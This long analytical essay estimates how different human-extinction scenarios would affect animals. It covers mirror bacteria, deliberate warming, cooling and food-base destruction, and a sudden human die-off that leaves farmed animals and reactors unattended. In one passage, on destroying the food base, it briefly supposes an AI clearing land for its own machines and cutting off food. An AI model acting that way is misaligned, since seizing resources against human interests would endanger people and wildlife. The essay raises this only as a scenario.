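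Insects might gain from the loss of bats. In 2024 the economist Eyal Frank found that farmers in American counties used about 31% more insecticide after white-nose syndrome arrived and killed bats, which suggests that the bats had been eating enough pests to reduce the need for spraying. If no farmers were left to spray, the insects would presumably multiply until other predators or a lack of food stopped them.

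Because of these effects, counting only infected animals underestimates the toll for some species and misses gains for others. In the cases studied so far, the effects are mostly local and smaller than the loss from the disease itself. That might not hold if a pathogen also killed plants.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the most extreme case for this route, because they might infect a very broad range of hosts and persist indefinitely. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known organisms build proteins almost entirely from left-handed components, and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Experts quoted in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) think it would take another 10 to 30 years to overcome the technical obstacles to making one.

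The main warning about mirror bacteria came in December 2024, when 38 scientists published an article in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. Several of them had once hoped to create such bacteria. The article's manuscript, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues), argues that immune systems might not detect mirror bacteria. Animals recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and in mirror bacteria those shapes are reversed. Bacteria routinely enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed the animal.

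This is why the host range could be so wide. A virus has to be adapted to its host, but a mirror bacterium would need no special adaptation to infect a seal or a sparrow if both animals' defences failed in the same way. People with inherited immune deficiencies offer a rough comparison. Vaughn Cooper, a microbiologist and one of the 38, says in ASM's *Mirror Bacteria* (2025) that even a few gaps in the ability to recognise microbes can make harmless bacteria dangerous.

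For similar reasons, mirror bacteria could persist in soil and water. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microscopic predators that eat bacteria might not recognise or digest them. If they did persist, they could expose animals repeatedly. A population would then no longer be safe once it became sparse, and the equation for an epidemic that runs out of victims wouldn't apply.

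Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans", and they say that even a mirror bacterium that infects fewer species could do irreversible harm. The technical report, as quoted in The Debrief's *Scientists Fear "Mirror Life" Synthetically Produced in the Lab*, warns that mirror bacteria might drive vulnerable plants and animals extinct, and that losing keystone species, on which many others depend, could cause severe disruption. It adds that there would be little realistic prospect of preventing this once the bacteria had spread.

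The scientists have identified a way the toll could be enormous, but they have not estimated it. These statements give no figures for the share of species affected, the death rate or how long mirror bacteria would last, and "cannot rule out" is compatible with a very low probability.

Other bodies mostly agree with them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites a separate review by a German biosafety committee that supported the key findings. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes catastrophic harm to animals and ecosystems as plausible, and says it would probably be impossible to develop and deliver treatments for every affected species. The second point is hard to dispute, since people struggle to vaccinate wild animals against even one disease in one region. But these reviews assess the same theoretical argument, so their agreement isn't new evidence about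 animals.

RAND's recent work on mirror life is about policy. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) accepts the experts' assessment as reason enough to plan, and concludes that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists because the biological disruption could be irreversible. A companion paper, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), advises governments to use analogies carefully. Estimating the toll requires the same care. Most species that arrive somewhere new fail to establish themselves, so when people compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species, as they often do, they are drawing on famous exceptions.

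### The disagreement over mirror bacteria

The National Academies held a workshop on the subject in September 2025, at the request of a fund whose advisers include 11 of the warning's authors. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record no consensus. Participants said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. They left open whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, whether predators would eat them and how quickly immune systems would respond.

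Ordinary bacteria break down dead matter, supply plants with nitrogen and feed small animals. In the slides *Mirror Biology & Environmental Health*, the microbiologist Karl Thompson, one of the participants, suggests that mirror microbes would take nutrients without doing any of this, because nothing would eat them and few organisms could break them down. Soil animals would then lose food even if they never became infected. The slides present this as a possibility and contain no measurements.

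According to a more sceptical set of slides, which the National Academies posted without a speaker's name, the alarm rests mostly on the assumptions that mirror bacteria would have few predators and that immune systems would not recognise them. Many single-celled predators aren't selective about what they eat. Some filter whatever is in the water and would probably swallow prey of either handedness. But a predator that swallows mirror bacteria and can't digest them may not control them for long.

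The sceptics have at least some data on nutrients. The slides show an ordinary bacterium growing far worse on sugar and amino acids of the wrong handedness, which is the situation a mirror bacterium would face in nature. The speaker calls this example extreme but thinks the handicap is general. According to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, many of the 38 scientists had expected the same problem but concluded that enough usable food exists, because some nutrients have no handedness. The two positions are compatible because a mirror bacterium might grow slowly and still spread if very little killed it, but nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

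Experiments are closer to settling the argument over immunity. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, tells BBC Science Focus that short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He expects mirror organisms to be less dangerous than drug-resistant pathogens that already exist or could jump from animals. In the conference talk *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens*, Stamper (2026) suggests that some of the older results may instead be due to ordinary amino acids contaminating the samples. Most published studies found weak antibody responses or none, and no study has reported a strong response to a complex mirror protein.

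Antibodies are only part of an animal's defences. Kamat (2025), in *Mirror Image Biology*, lists several that don't depend on handedness and should still work, though perhaps more slowly. Sweere (2026), in *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules*, agrees that some might work but calls their effectiveness uncertain, and compares the likely infections to those in people with severe immune deficiencies. Ireland (2026), in the *Biologist* article *Danger in the mirror*, describes the evidence on immune evasion as less certain than that on antibiotics, and quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who says the question should not be hard to test. Tests can use individual mirror molecules, which don't pose the danger that a living mirror organism might.

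According to the sceptical slides, a mirror bacterium would also make a poor pathogen, because mirror versions of the tools that ordinary bacteria use to attack a host would not fit the host's molecules. This is a good reason to doubt that it would cause a fast, aggressive disease, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would cause the slow infection Adamala and colleagues describe, in which the bacteria do harm just by multiplying unchecked.

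Sceptics correctly point out that nobody has shown mirror bacteria could establish themselves in nature, and if they could not, the toll would be close to zero. If the bacteria did establish themselves, it would be harder to argue that the harm would stay small, because immune defences would have to hold in almost every kind of animal, and researchers have tested mirror molecules in only a few. Some groups might resist while others collapse, as happened among amphibians with the chytrid fungus.

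Arthropods would dominate any count of deaths, but they are the animals immunologists know least about. Insects don't make antibodies, so results from mice and people may not carry over to them. Soil arthropods already live surrounded by bacteria, so they could have robust general defences or be the first exposed.

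## Estimating the toll of deliberate ecosystem disruption

Deliberate ecosystem disruption kills people by taking away things that other animals also need, so they would suffer too. Every animal needs food and a tolerable temperature, and nearly all need oxygen. A pathogen, by contrast, doesn't directly harm animals it can't infect. Someone could disrupt ecosystems by making the climate unliveable, or by destroying the plants, soils or waters that people get their food from. Evidence about the toll comes from the fossil record, with some from wars and government campaigns that destroyed food sources on a smaller scale.

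### How heat kills animals

Mammals and birds keep their bodies at a steady temperature and shed extra heat mainly by evaporating water, through sweating or panting. This stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Heat and humidity are usually measured together as the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. A person can't survive a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for more than a few hours, and other mammals probably have similar limits. In November 2018, two days of air temperatures above 42 °C in northern Queensland killed about 23,000 spectacled flying foxes, roughly a third of the species' Australian population.

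Insects and fish are about as warm as their surroundings. In *Future diversity and lifespan of metazoans under global warming and oxygen depletion*, Kaiho (2026) cites upper temperature limits for the survival of cold-blooded animals. On land, the limits are 45 to 47 °C in the tropics and middle latitudes, and 35 to 40 °C nearer the poles. In the sea, they are 40 to 45 °C in warm regions, but only 10 to 20 °C towards the poles.

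Heat can make populations collapse at temperatures too low to kill the animals, because breeding fails first. Parratt and colleagues (2021) studied 43 species of fruit fly and found that the temperatures that sterilise males are a better predictor of where each species lives than the temperatures that kill it.

In the sea, oxygen may run out before the heat becomes deadly. Warm water holds less oxygen, and fish need more oxygen as they warm. Heating also makes surface water lighter, so less of it sinks and carries oxygen to the deep sea. Large, active fish such as tuna would be among the first to suffocate, while jellyfish and some worms would last much longer. A 2018 simulation by Justin Penn, Curtis Deutsch and colleagues suggests that warming and oxygen loss together explain more than half of the marine extinctions at the end of the Permian period, 252 million years ago. Losses were worst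 near the poles, because tropical animals could move to cooler water but polar animals had none to move to.

### How hot it would have to get

Kaiho's 2026 paper models the next 1.5 billion years, in which a brightening sun slowly heats the Earth. In the model, land animals die out in about 900 million years and sea animals in about a billion. Only the temperatures matter here. Kaiho assumes that animals disappear from any habitat where the daily high averages more than 46 °C in the warmest month, and works out how hot the whole Earth would have to be for that to happen.

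| Average surface temperature of the Earth | Effect in Kaiho's model |
|---|---|
| 14 °C | Today |
| 36 °C | Deep water loses so much oxygen that 90% of deep-sea animal families can die out |
| 37 °C | Too hot for surface land animals within 30 degrees of the equator, half of the Earth's area |
| 43 °C | Too hot for surface land animals everywhere, and for burrowing animals outside the polar regions |
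| 47 °C | Too hot for deep-sea animals |

Burrows help because soil reduces seasonal temperature swings. At a depth of 2.5 metres, the warmest month is only about 2 °C hotter than the yearly average, compared with about 8 °C at one metre. But most underground animals today live only about 10 cm down. Some evidence that burrows protect animals from heat comes from Riddell and colleagues (2021), who compared modern surveys of the Mojave Desert with surveys from a century ago. Bird communities had collapsed while small mammals had held steady, which the researchers attributed largely to the mammals' burrows.

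Animals in burrows and the deep sea would still run short of food from the surface, as they would in a long darkness. In Kaiho's model, the last burrowing animals die out at the same time as the surface animals. When Kaiho reran it without the food shortage, land animals lasted about 100 million years longer. Few groups could use these refuges anyway, since only about 5% of land vertebrate families live underground.

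These thresholds are probably too high for a deliberate warming. A single limit of 46 °C overestimates the heat tolerance of mammals, birds and polar animals, and it doesn't account for humidity. The warming in the model also builds up over a very long time, while a deliberate warming might take decades or centuries.

The temperature that would kill every human is also uncertain. Sherwood and Huber (2010) calculated that warming of 11 to 12 °C, which would raise the Earth's average to about 26 °C, would bring lethal humid heat to the places where most people now live. It would still leave people alive near the poles and in cooled buildings. Killing everyone by heat alone would take considerably more warming, which the industrial greenhouse gases that RAND considered could in principle cause. By then, wild mammals and birds would be nearly extinct, apart from some in the coolest places, and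 most fish would probably be dead. Soil arthropods would be the most likely to keep large populations, mainly in the polar regions, though nobody has estimated how large.

### Two past warmings

The end-Permian extinction, or Great Dying, is the closest known match for such a catastrophe. Volcanoes in Siberia released enough carbon dioxide to heat the Earth by perhaps 10 °C, and more species died out than in any other known extinction. In *Early Triassic super-greenhouse climate driven by vegetation collapse*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) cite losses of 81% to 94% of marine invertebrate species and 89% of the genera (groups of related species) of four-limbed land animals. Insects lost 35% of their families, according to Kaiho, while land vertebrates lost 54%.

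Forests nearly vanished, and plants between 5 cm and 2 metres high replaced lowland forests that had stood up to 50 metres tall. Xu and colleagues mapped plant fossils from before and after the extinction and compared each kind of vegetation with similar plants today. They estimated that plant growth on land fell by about 70%. Land animals almost disappear from the fossil record between 30° north and 40° south, and the survivors were mostly in cooler places, such as Siberia and mountains further south.

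The heat then lasted for about 5 million years, although carbon dioxide should have returned to normal about 100,000 years after the eruptions. Plants remove carbon dioxide from the air when their remains turn into peat and coal, and their roots speed up the chemical breakdown of rock, which also absorbs the gas. The team ran a climate model once with plant growth held steady and once with the loss of plants estimated from fossils. In the first run, the Earth began to cool as soon as the eruptions stopped. In the second, the equator stayed at 33 to 34 °C for about 5 million years.

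This is good evidence that dead forests can prolong a hot climate, but not that they were the only cause. The result depends on how strongly plants speed up the breakdown of rock, which is poorly known. The model also leaves out two other proposed explanations, slower erosion and changes in ocean chemistry, because both are hard to quantify.

The warming of 56 million years ago, called the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, was much less deadly. The Earth warmed by 5 to 6 °C over several thousand years and stayed warm for between 100,000 and 200,000 years. One group of single-celled deep-sea organisms lost between 30% and 50% of its species, but there was no mass extinction of animals. Many mammals moved between continents through the far north, which was warm enough to live in. Some became smaller, including the earliest known horse, which shrank by about 30% and then grew again as the climate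 cooled. Tropical forests in Colombia and Venezuela became more diverse.

The most obvious difference is the size of the warming. When temperatures rose by 5 or 6 °C 56 million years ago, most regions stayed habitable and animals could still move somewhere cooler, while the 10 °C rise during the Siberian eruptions made much of the tropics lethal. The eruptions also released other harmful substances, and acid rain, toxic metals and ozone loss may all have added to the deaths. Forests survived the smaller warming, so they could help bring the temperature down again.

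A third warming helps to separate these causes. Xu, Gurung and colleagues (2025) report in *Contrasting vegetation and climate regulation at the Permian-Triassic and Triassic-Jurassic hyperthermals* that vegetation also helped the Earth cool quickly after the eruptions at the end of the Triassic period, 201 million years ago. Those eruptions still caused a mass extinction, in which about a fifth of land vertebrate and marine families died out. Surviving forests therefore seem to shorten a hot period, but they don't prevent heavy losses at its start.

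A deliberate warming that killed every human would resemble the end of the Permian much more than the milder warming 56 million years ago, and it would probably be faster than both. People already release carbon about ten times as fast as it entered the air during the milder event. Animals had thousands of years to move north then, but would have only decades or centuries in a deliberate warming. Moderate warming wouldn't kill every human, though Horta and Rozas may well be right that a moderately warmer Earth would hold more land animals.

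### Deliberate cooling

Someone could also cool the Earth on purpose. The best-studied method is to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, which some scientists have proposed as a remedy for global warming. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, found the likely effects on ecosystems mixed and very uncertain. On current evidence, they don't think those effects could directly cause a global catastrophe, which they define as the loss of 10% to 25% of humanity along with disruption of a critical global system. Human extinction would require far more. But they point out that hardly anyone has modelled the worst cases, such as several countries cooling the Earth at once without coordinating.

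Using particles in the air to cool the planet very strongly would harm animals in much the same way as soot from a nuclear war, for as long as someone kept the cooling going. The particles could also do harm if people were using them to offset a large warming and died out for another reason. They would fall out of the air within a year or two, and the warming would return much faster than animals could adapt.

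### Destroying the food base

People get most of their plant calories from a few crops, so a catastrophe could destroy most of the world's farming and leave wild plants largely unharmed. Wild animals such as deer and beetles would then lose little, and some would gain from abandoned fields. But human survivors could still fish, hunt, gather wild plants and live on stored food. To starve every human, the destruction would have to extend to most wild plants and fisheries, which would starve other animals too.

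On land, plant-eaters and their predators would go hungry first and scavengers and soil animals last, as probably happened after the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous. In rivers and coastal seas, rotting plants would use up oxygen, and fish could suffocate before they starved. An AI that cleared land for its own machines would have much the same effect, even if it wasn't trying to cut off anyone's food.

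### Past attacks on ecosystems

During the Vietnam War, the United States sprayed herbicides on forests to expose enemy forces and on crops to deny them food. In *Herbicides in Warfare*, Westing (1989) estimates that the United States sprayed about 10% of South Vietnam at least once, including 19% of the dense inland forest and 30% of the mangroves. Leaves fell within two or three weeks. A single spraying killed about a tenth of the inland trees outright. Repeated spraying killed far more, and about a third of the affected area was sprayed more than once. The soil couldn't hold the nutrients from all the fallen leaves, so it lost much of its fertility as they washed away.

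The figures for animals are much less reliable. According to a user comment on the wildlife site JungleDragon that quotes Wikipedia, a Harvard biologist surveyed a sprayed forest and found 24 bird species and 5 mammal species. Two unsprayed forests nearby had 145 and 170 bird species, and 30 and 55 mammal species. If these numbers are right, the sprayed forest had about 85% fewer bird species than the unsprayed ones. But the forests may have differed before the war, bombing and hunting may have contributed, and a count of species doesn't show how many animals died.

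The damage lasted in some places because tough grasses and bamboo spread where trees had died and stopped the forest from growing back. Three wildlife specialists quoted in The Independent think the spraying changed where species live, especially in wetlands.

In the 1990s Saddam Hussein's government drained the Mesopotamian marshes of southern Iraq, which removed the fish, reeds and water that the people there lived on. By 2000, less than 10% of the roughly 15,000 square kilometres of marsh was left, according to Scientific American's *Reflooding Restores Wildlife to Iraqi Marshes*. National Wildlife Federation's *Resurrecting Eden* lists the smooth-coated otter, a local bandicoot rat and a fish called the bunni among the species harmed.

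After the government fell in 2003, residents broke the dams and water returned. Richardson and Hussain (2006), in *Restoring the Garden of Eden*, found that native plants, invertebrates, fish and birds were returning remarkably fast to the 39% of the marshes that had water again by September 2005, though their numbers were still below historical levels. Scientists had feared that salt and poisons in the dried soil would prevent a recovery. Surveyors visited the marshes every summer and winter for several years from 2005 and found that no breeding bird species had died out there, according to the waterbird treaty organisation AEWA. However, the previous survey was in 1979, so nobody knows how many birds there were just before the draining.

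The Gulf War of 1991 released about 7 million barrels of oil into the Persian Gulf, most of it deliberately. Cedre, a French centre that studies oil spills, estimates that the oil directly killed 30,000 seabirds. That is far fewer than bird flu has killed, but the harm on shore was worse than the bird deaths suggest. *Marine environmental risks from armed conflict in the Persian Gulf* (Samimi-Namin, Burt and colleagues, 2026) describes oil along some 700 km of coast, where mudflats, mangroves and salt marshes lost much of their biodiversity.

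The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, reported that bird and fish populations had fully recovered within three years, and that some catches were larger than before because fishing had stopped. Samimi-Namin and colleagues say that early surveys were also encouraging, but that later ones found thick layers of buried oil, and that the salt marshes may need more than a century to recover. These accounts could both be true, because birds and fish can move in from cleaner water, while crabs and worms have to live in the local mud. Some coral reefs and seagrass beds showed no clear lasting damage. All of these judgements are uncertain because there are no good surveys from before the war.

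China's campaign against sparrows killed far more animals than the Gulf War oil did. In 1958 the government ordered people to exterminate sparrows because the birds ate grain. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 2 billion birds killed in two years, equal to 4% of all the birds thought to be alive today. The sparrows were the target, so their deaths don't count as collateral harm, but the wider effects on the ecosystem were accidental. Sparrows feed insects to their chicks, and without sparrows, insects reportedly stripped the trees in several cities.

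No one had counted sparrows county by county, so Frank and colleagues used an ecological model to estimate how well each county suited the birds. After the campaign began, harvests fell more in the counties that suited sparrows best. The researchers attribute nearly 2 million human deaths to the loss of sparrows, between 4% and 12% of the deaths in the famine of 1959 to 1961. Starving every human would be difficult partly because farmers can switch crops. In this case, they limited the damage by planting more sweet potatoes, which grow underground and suffer less from pests.

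By 1965 the rice and wheat harvests were back to normal, according to a Cato Institute summary of the research. China had reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though Frank and colleagues had trouble confirming it. To rebuild a population of 2 billion in five years, those birds alone would have had to multiply about sixfold every year. That is hardly possible, since most young sparrows die in their first year. Either many sparrows had survived in China or flown in from elsewhere, or the harvests recovered before the sparrows did.

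### Why a global case would be different

In the marshes, the Gulf and China, animals could return from undamaged areas. Water carried fish and insect larvae into the Iraqi marshes, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Marshes Once More*, and birds followed. The water came largely from two years of record snowmelt in Turkey and Iran. Richardson and Hussain still worried that the restored marshes were too isolated from each other and that some species might die out locally.

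If the damage were global, all new animals would have to come from the few survivors. This matters less than it seems to as long as some survive and the habitat recovers. Suppose a share s of a population is left, and it can grow at a rate r when there is plenty of room. In the standard model of a population that levels off as it fills its habitat, the time until it is back to half its old size is:

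t = ln((1 − s) / s) / r

With r at 0.3 per year, a population cut to 10% needs about 7 years to recover, and one cut to 0.01% needs about 31. Reducing the survivors by a factor of 1,000 therefore adds only 23 years. But a species can't recover if it has no survivors or if its habitat stays ruined.

The local cases therefore show which animals suffer first and how fast they can return when conditions improve, but not how many species would go extinct or how long conditions would stay bad if the whole Earth were affected. People also did much of the repair in these cases, such as breaking the dams in Iraq and ending the sparrow campaign, and nobody would be there to do it after human extinction.

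### How long the damage would last

The table applies the formula for a delayed recovery, N × f × (D + T), to 50 billion birds. The first four rows use guesses about how far bird numbers fall and for how long, and the last uses plant growth after the end-Permian extinction.

| Case | Fall in birds | Years before recovery (D) + recovery time (T) | Bird-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe nuclear winter | 70% | 7 + 10 | 600 billion |
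| Food base destroyed, climate unchanged | 90% | 50 + 50 | 4.5 trillion |
| Extreme heat for 1,000 years | 90% | 1,000 + 100 | 50 trillion |
| Extreme heat for 100,000 years | 90% | 100,000 + 100 | 4.5 quadrillion |
| Like the end-Permian extinction | 72%, later 51% | About 5 million in all | 150 quadrillion |

In the last row, plant growth was about 72% below normal for the first 2 million years and 51% below for the next 3.2 million. If bird numbers fell in proportion, the loss would be (0.72 × 2 million) + (0.51 × 3.2 million), or about 3 million bird-years for every bird now alive.

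A thousand years of extreme heat would remove about 80 times as many bird-years as the nuclear winter, although bird numbers would fall only slightly further. A thousand years is plausible for the longest-lived of the gases that RAND considered. The longer cases are more speculative, but they can't be dismissed, because heat severe enough to kill every human would almost certainly kill the tropical forests too. If Xu and colleagues are right, losing those forests could keep the Earth hot long after the original gases had gone.

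The huge differences in the table matter only to someone who counts future animals. Heat would kill 45 billion of the birds alive when the catastrophe begins, and nuclear winter would kill 35 billion. Someone who counts only animals already alive would therefore judge heat to be worse, but by less than a third.

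## Estimating the toll of a quiet extinction aimed only at humans

A quiet extinction could still harm animals. Most of the 31 billion land animals and roughly 100 billion fish on farms need people to supply food, water or air. People also look after reactors, dams and chemical plants that could harm wildlife if left unattended. On the other hand, people would no longer fish, hunt or clear land.

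The estimates here assume that all humans die within a few weeks and that nothing keeps the power grid running afterwards.

### Farmed animals without power

Thousands of chickens in a closed shed give off a lot of heat and moisture, and fans have to remove both. At a German farm, 117,000 chickens suffocated after a thunderstorm in 2011 cut the power and the backup generator did not start, according to The Local's *Power cut leaves 117,000 chickens to suffocate in factory farm* (2011). eFeedLink's *Power outage at New Zealand poultry farm* (2019) describes a similar failure that killed about 180,000 birds. In North Carolina, 45 minutes without power in hot weather killed 50,000 chickens, according to WATTAgNet's *Pilgrim's loses 50,000 chickens to heat*.

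The German report says chickens survive for only about 30 minutes without ventilation. Guidance from the University of Kentucky gives 20 to 30 minutes, but only once the still air is hotter than 36 °C, and a shed may take hours to get that hot. *Evaluation of Ventilation Shutdown in a Multi-level Caged System* (Eberle-Krish, Martin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that timed the whole process with 144 caged hens in a sealed room. The temperature rose from 23 °C to 39 °C in under two and a half hours. After 3.75 hours, 2.8% of the hens were still alive. This was one small trial during a North Carolina summer, and the team warned that ventilation shutdown might work less well in cooler seasons.

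The birds die of heatstroke, probably with pain, nausea and distress before they lose consciousness. News reports usually say that they suffocate, but Reyes-Illg, Martin and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research in *The Rise of Heatstroke as a Method of Depopulating Pigs and Poultry* and found that oxygen never falls low enough to kill them. Turkeys take about 50% longer to die than laying hens when farmers add heat to the sealed shed.

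Pigs are harder to kill this way. Grandin (2021), in *Methods to Prevent Future Severe Animal Welfare Problems Caused by COVID-19*, says that switching off the ventilation alone does not work as a method of killing them. Ventilation failure can still kill some pigs. The French accident database ARIA records 234 that died when a thunderstorm stopped the fans and the emergency openings malfunctioned. How many die probably depends largely on the weather and on how tightly the building is sealed. Pigs that survived the heat would still have no one to feed them, and their water would stop if it came from an electric pump.

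### Thirst and hunger

The Chornobaivka poultry farm in Ukraine shows how a large farm can fail even though its staff try to save it. Russian forces occupied the area in early March 2022, and shelling cut off the farm's electricity. The generators had two days' fuel, and local farmers supplied some more, the manager told RFD-TV in *Russia robs one of the world's top 20 poultry farms*. To save feed, the staff made the hens moult, which stops them laying. Eventually the ventilation failed and the hens died. About 4 million were dead by 11 April, according to the Ombudsman of Ukraine's *Kherson region is on the verge of ecological catastrophe* (2022). The owner later put the total at 4.4 million and blamed thirst and hunger, Mind.ua reports in *Russians destroyed production at Chornobaivka poultry farm*.

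The evacuation around the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011 is the best guide to how long different farm animals survive without people. Residents within 20 km left behind about 3,400 cows, 31,500 pigs and 630,000 chickens, according to *Distribution of Artificial Radionuclides in Abandoned Cattle in the Evacuation Zone*. Two months later, officials found about 1,300 cows (38%) and 200 pigs (0.6%) alive and thought that all the chickens were probably dead (3tres3, *Japan to cull livestock in no-go zone near Fukushima plant*, 2011).

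Survival depended mostly on whether an animal could get out. *And what of the animals?*, by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, gives a second-hand account of a vet's farm inspections about six weeks after the accident. The vet found most of the beef cattle alive because farmers had let them out to graze, while about 60% of the dairy cows in barns had died. The vet also said that about 70% of pigs in barns with automatic feeders were alive. If only 200 pigs were left three weeks later, either few barns had such feeders or the feed ran out.

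These numbers slightly understate how many farm animals would die if humans went extinct. Otani reports in *Farm animals starving to death in 20-km evacuation zone* that there were signs people had sneaked back in to look after cattle before the government closed the zone on 22 April. The earthquake and tsunami must also have killed some animals, which inflates the toll, but probably not enough to explain the loss of nearly every pig and chicken.

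### Farmed fish

Fish in crowded tanks could die even sooner than chickens. At a state salmon hatchery in Washington, a storm in December 2018 stopped the pumps that supplied fresh water and the backup generator failed to start, killing roughly 6 million young salmon. A manager told the television station KIRO 7 that fish start to die within 15 to 20 minutes of such a failure.

Most farmed fish don't live in hatcheries, though. Intensive farms need machines to oxygenate the water constantly, according to the Global Seafood Alliance's *Dissolved oxygen is a major concern in aquaculture*. But the Alliance also notes that tilapia ponds often have no such machines, and that fish in cages and net pens get their oxygen from the surrounding sea or lake. Salmon in a net pen could still breathe but would starve over weeks or months, unless a storm tore the net first. Carp and tilapia in a pond that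 doesn't need machines can eat what grows there, so some might survive and breed.

Nobody seems to have counted how many farmed fish depend on powered equipment, which makes this the weakest part of the estimate.

### The slaughterhouse closures of 2020

Outbreaks of COVID-19 among workers closed many American slaughterhouses in spring 2020, while farms kept their staff and electricity. *COVID-19 Effects on Livestock Production* (Marchant-Forde and Boyle, 2020) reports that pig slaughter fell by 45% at the worst point, leaving about 250,000 pigs a day with nowhere to go. Chickens grow so fast that a full shed exceeds European limits on crowding within a week after the planned slaughter date. A farm that only breeds pigs becomes critically overcrowded in four or five days if no piglets can leave, whereas one that fattens pigs takes about 78 days.

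As a result, farmers killed hundreds of thousands of pigs, some by sealing barns and adding heat and steam. Reyes-Illg and colleagues describe one set of such killings in which groups of adult pigs took nearly two hours on average to fall silent.

If a disease killed people over several weeks, slaughterhouses might close well before the power failed. Some animals would then spend their last weeks in increasingly crowded barns, and farmers who were still healthy might cull others. But overcrowding would add few deaths, because nearly all housed animals would die anyway once their keepers did.

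### How many farmed animals would die

The death ranges in this table are guesses based on Fukushima and on how farmers keep each kind of animal. The 2014 numbers of cattle, pigs, sheep and goats come from *Animal Welfare and Livestock Supply Chain Sustainability Under the COVID-19 Outbreak*.

| Group | Alive at one time | Deaths in the first year | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 24 billion | 22 to 24 billion | Some backyard birds can find food |
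| Pigs | 1 billion | 0.9 to 1 billion | A few escape or live outdoors |
| Cattle | 1.5 billion | 0.5 to 1 billion | Many graze, but fences and dry troughs trap some |
| Sheep and goats | 2.2 billion | 0.2 to 1 billion | Most live outdoors, and predators would take some |
| Farmed fish | About 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion | Unknown share in aerated water |

The total for these land animals is 24 to 27 billion. People kill over 80 billion a year, so the die-off would equal about four months of ordinary slaughter. Fishcount estimates that people killed 124 billion farmed fish in 2019, so even the loss of every farmed fish would equal about ten months of ordinary killing. Aquaculture has grown since then, which raises both numbers. The estimated 230 billion farmed shrimp would add more deaths than all the other groups combined, and many of them live in aerated ponds.

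Most of these animals would have died soon anyway, so they would lose little life. The main harm would be how they die. Suppose half of all chickens overheat and take four hours to die, and the other half die of thirst over three days. Deaths from thirst would then account for about 95% of the total time spent dying. Slower deaths could easily cause more suffering than the sudden ventilation failures that get most of the news coverage.

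A slower extinction would be far easier on farmed animals, while the other routes would mostly change what kills them. If humans were sterilised, farmers would have decades to stop breeding animals, and reducing production takes only about two months for chickens and at least three for pigs, according to *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Welfare of Animals in Australia*. The last old people might still neglect a few herds. In a nuclear winter, hungry people would slaughter many animals for meat, and cold would kill many of the rest. A pathogen with a broad host range would infect some livestock, and vets would probably kill whole herds to contain it before dying themselves. Deliberate ecosystem disruption would cause heat or feed shortages while farmers were still alive, so they would slaughter or abandon animals in stages.

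### Pets, zoo animals and escaped livestock

Most pets locked indoors would die of thirst within days, as would many animals in zoos and laboratories. Aquariums depend on electric pumps, and the New Orleans aquarium lost most of its 10,000 fish in 2005 after Hurricane Katrina cut the power and the backup generator failed.

Animals that got out would have better prospects. Cats went on breeding in the area around Fukushima after people left, according to *Transition of Radioactive Cesium Deposition in Reproductive Organs of Free-Roaming Cats*, and volunteers began neutering them in 2013. Escaped pigs interbred with wild boar. *A comprehensive dose evaluation project concerning animals* (Takahashi, Inoue and colleagues, 2015) found no significant abnormalities in routine blood tests of cattle that had lived loose in the zone, though the animals may have been under slight stress.

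Jo writes in *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* that domestic animals are very unlikely to persist in their current form. Predators would kill them off or, in the case of dogs and horses, later generations would resemble their wild ancestors. This is probably right for meat chickens, which grow so heavy that many have trouble walking, but it looks too pessimistic for cattle. A farmer left five cattle on Amsterdam Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, in 1871, and their descendants numbered about 2,000 a century later. The island had no predators, but many places where cattle live now don't either, because people have killed off the wolves and big cats.

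### Reactors and spent fuel

Nuclear reactors shut down automatically when the grid fails, but their fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling. Backup generators run the cooling pumps until their diesel runs out, usually after about a week. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled most of the generators, and fuel in the first reactor began to melt within hours. Many unattended reactors would probably melt down, although some newer designs can cool themselves for longer.

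As a rough upper guess, reactor accidents would affect about 2.1 million square kilometres, or 1.4% of the Earth's land. This assumes that each of the world's roughly 440 power reactors would create a zone as large as the area people left around Chernobyl, which covers about 4,700 square kilometres in Ukraine and Belarus. Most accidents would be smaller. Takahashi and colleagues cite estimates that Fukushima released a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl, and that over 80% of Fukushima's release went into the Pacific.

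Spent nuclear fuel could add to the harm. Power companies keep it in pools of water for years after use, and without pumps the water would slowly boil away. Some of the hottest fuel might then catch fire. A crowded pool can hold several times as much radioactive caesium as Chernobyl released. No such fire has happened, so estimates of its likelihood and reach come only from models. Older fuel stored in dry steel and concrete containers cools without power.

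The direct harm near Chernobyl was severe but covered a small area. Radiation killed pine trees on several square kilometres next to the plant. Small animals in the forest litter 3 to 7 km away declined by a factor of about 30 within two months, then recovered within about two and a half years as others moved in. Reactor accidents would therefore kill many animals locally and contaminate wide areas more weakly. The local effects are fairly well known, but scientists disagree about the effects of low doses over many generations.

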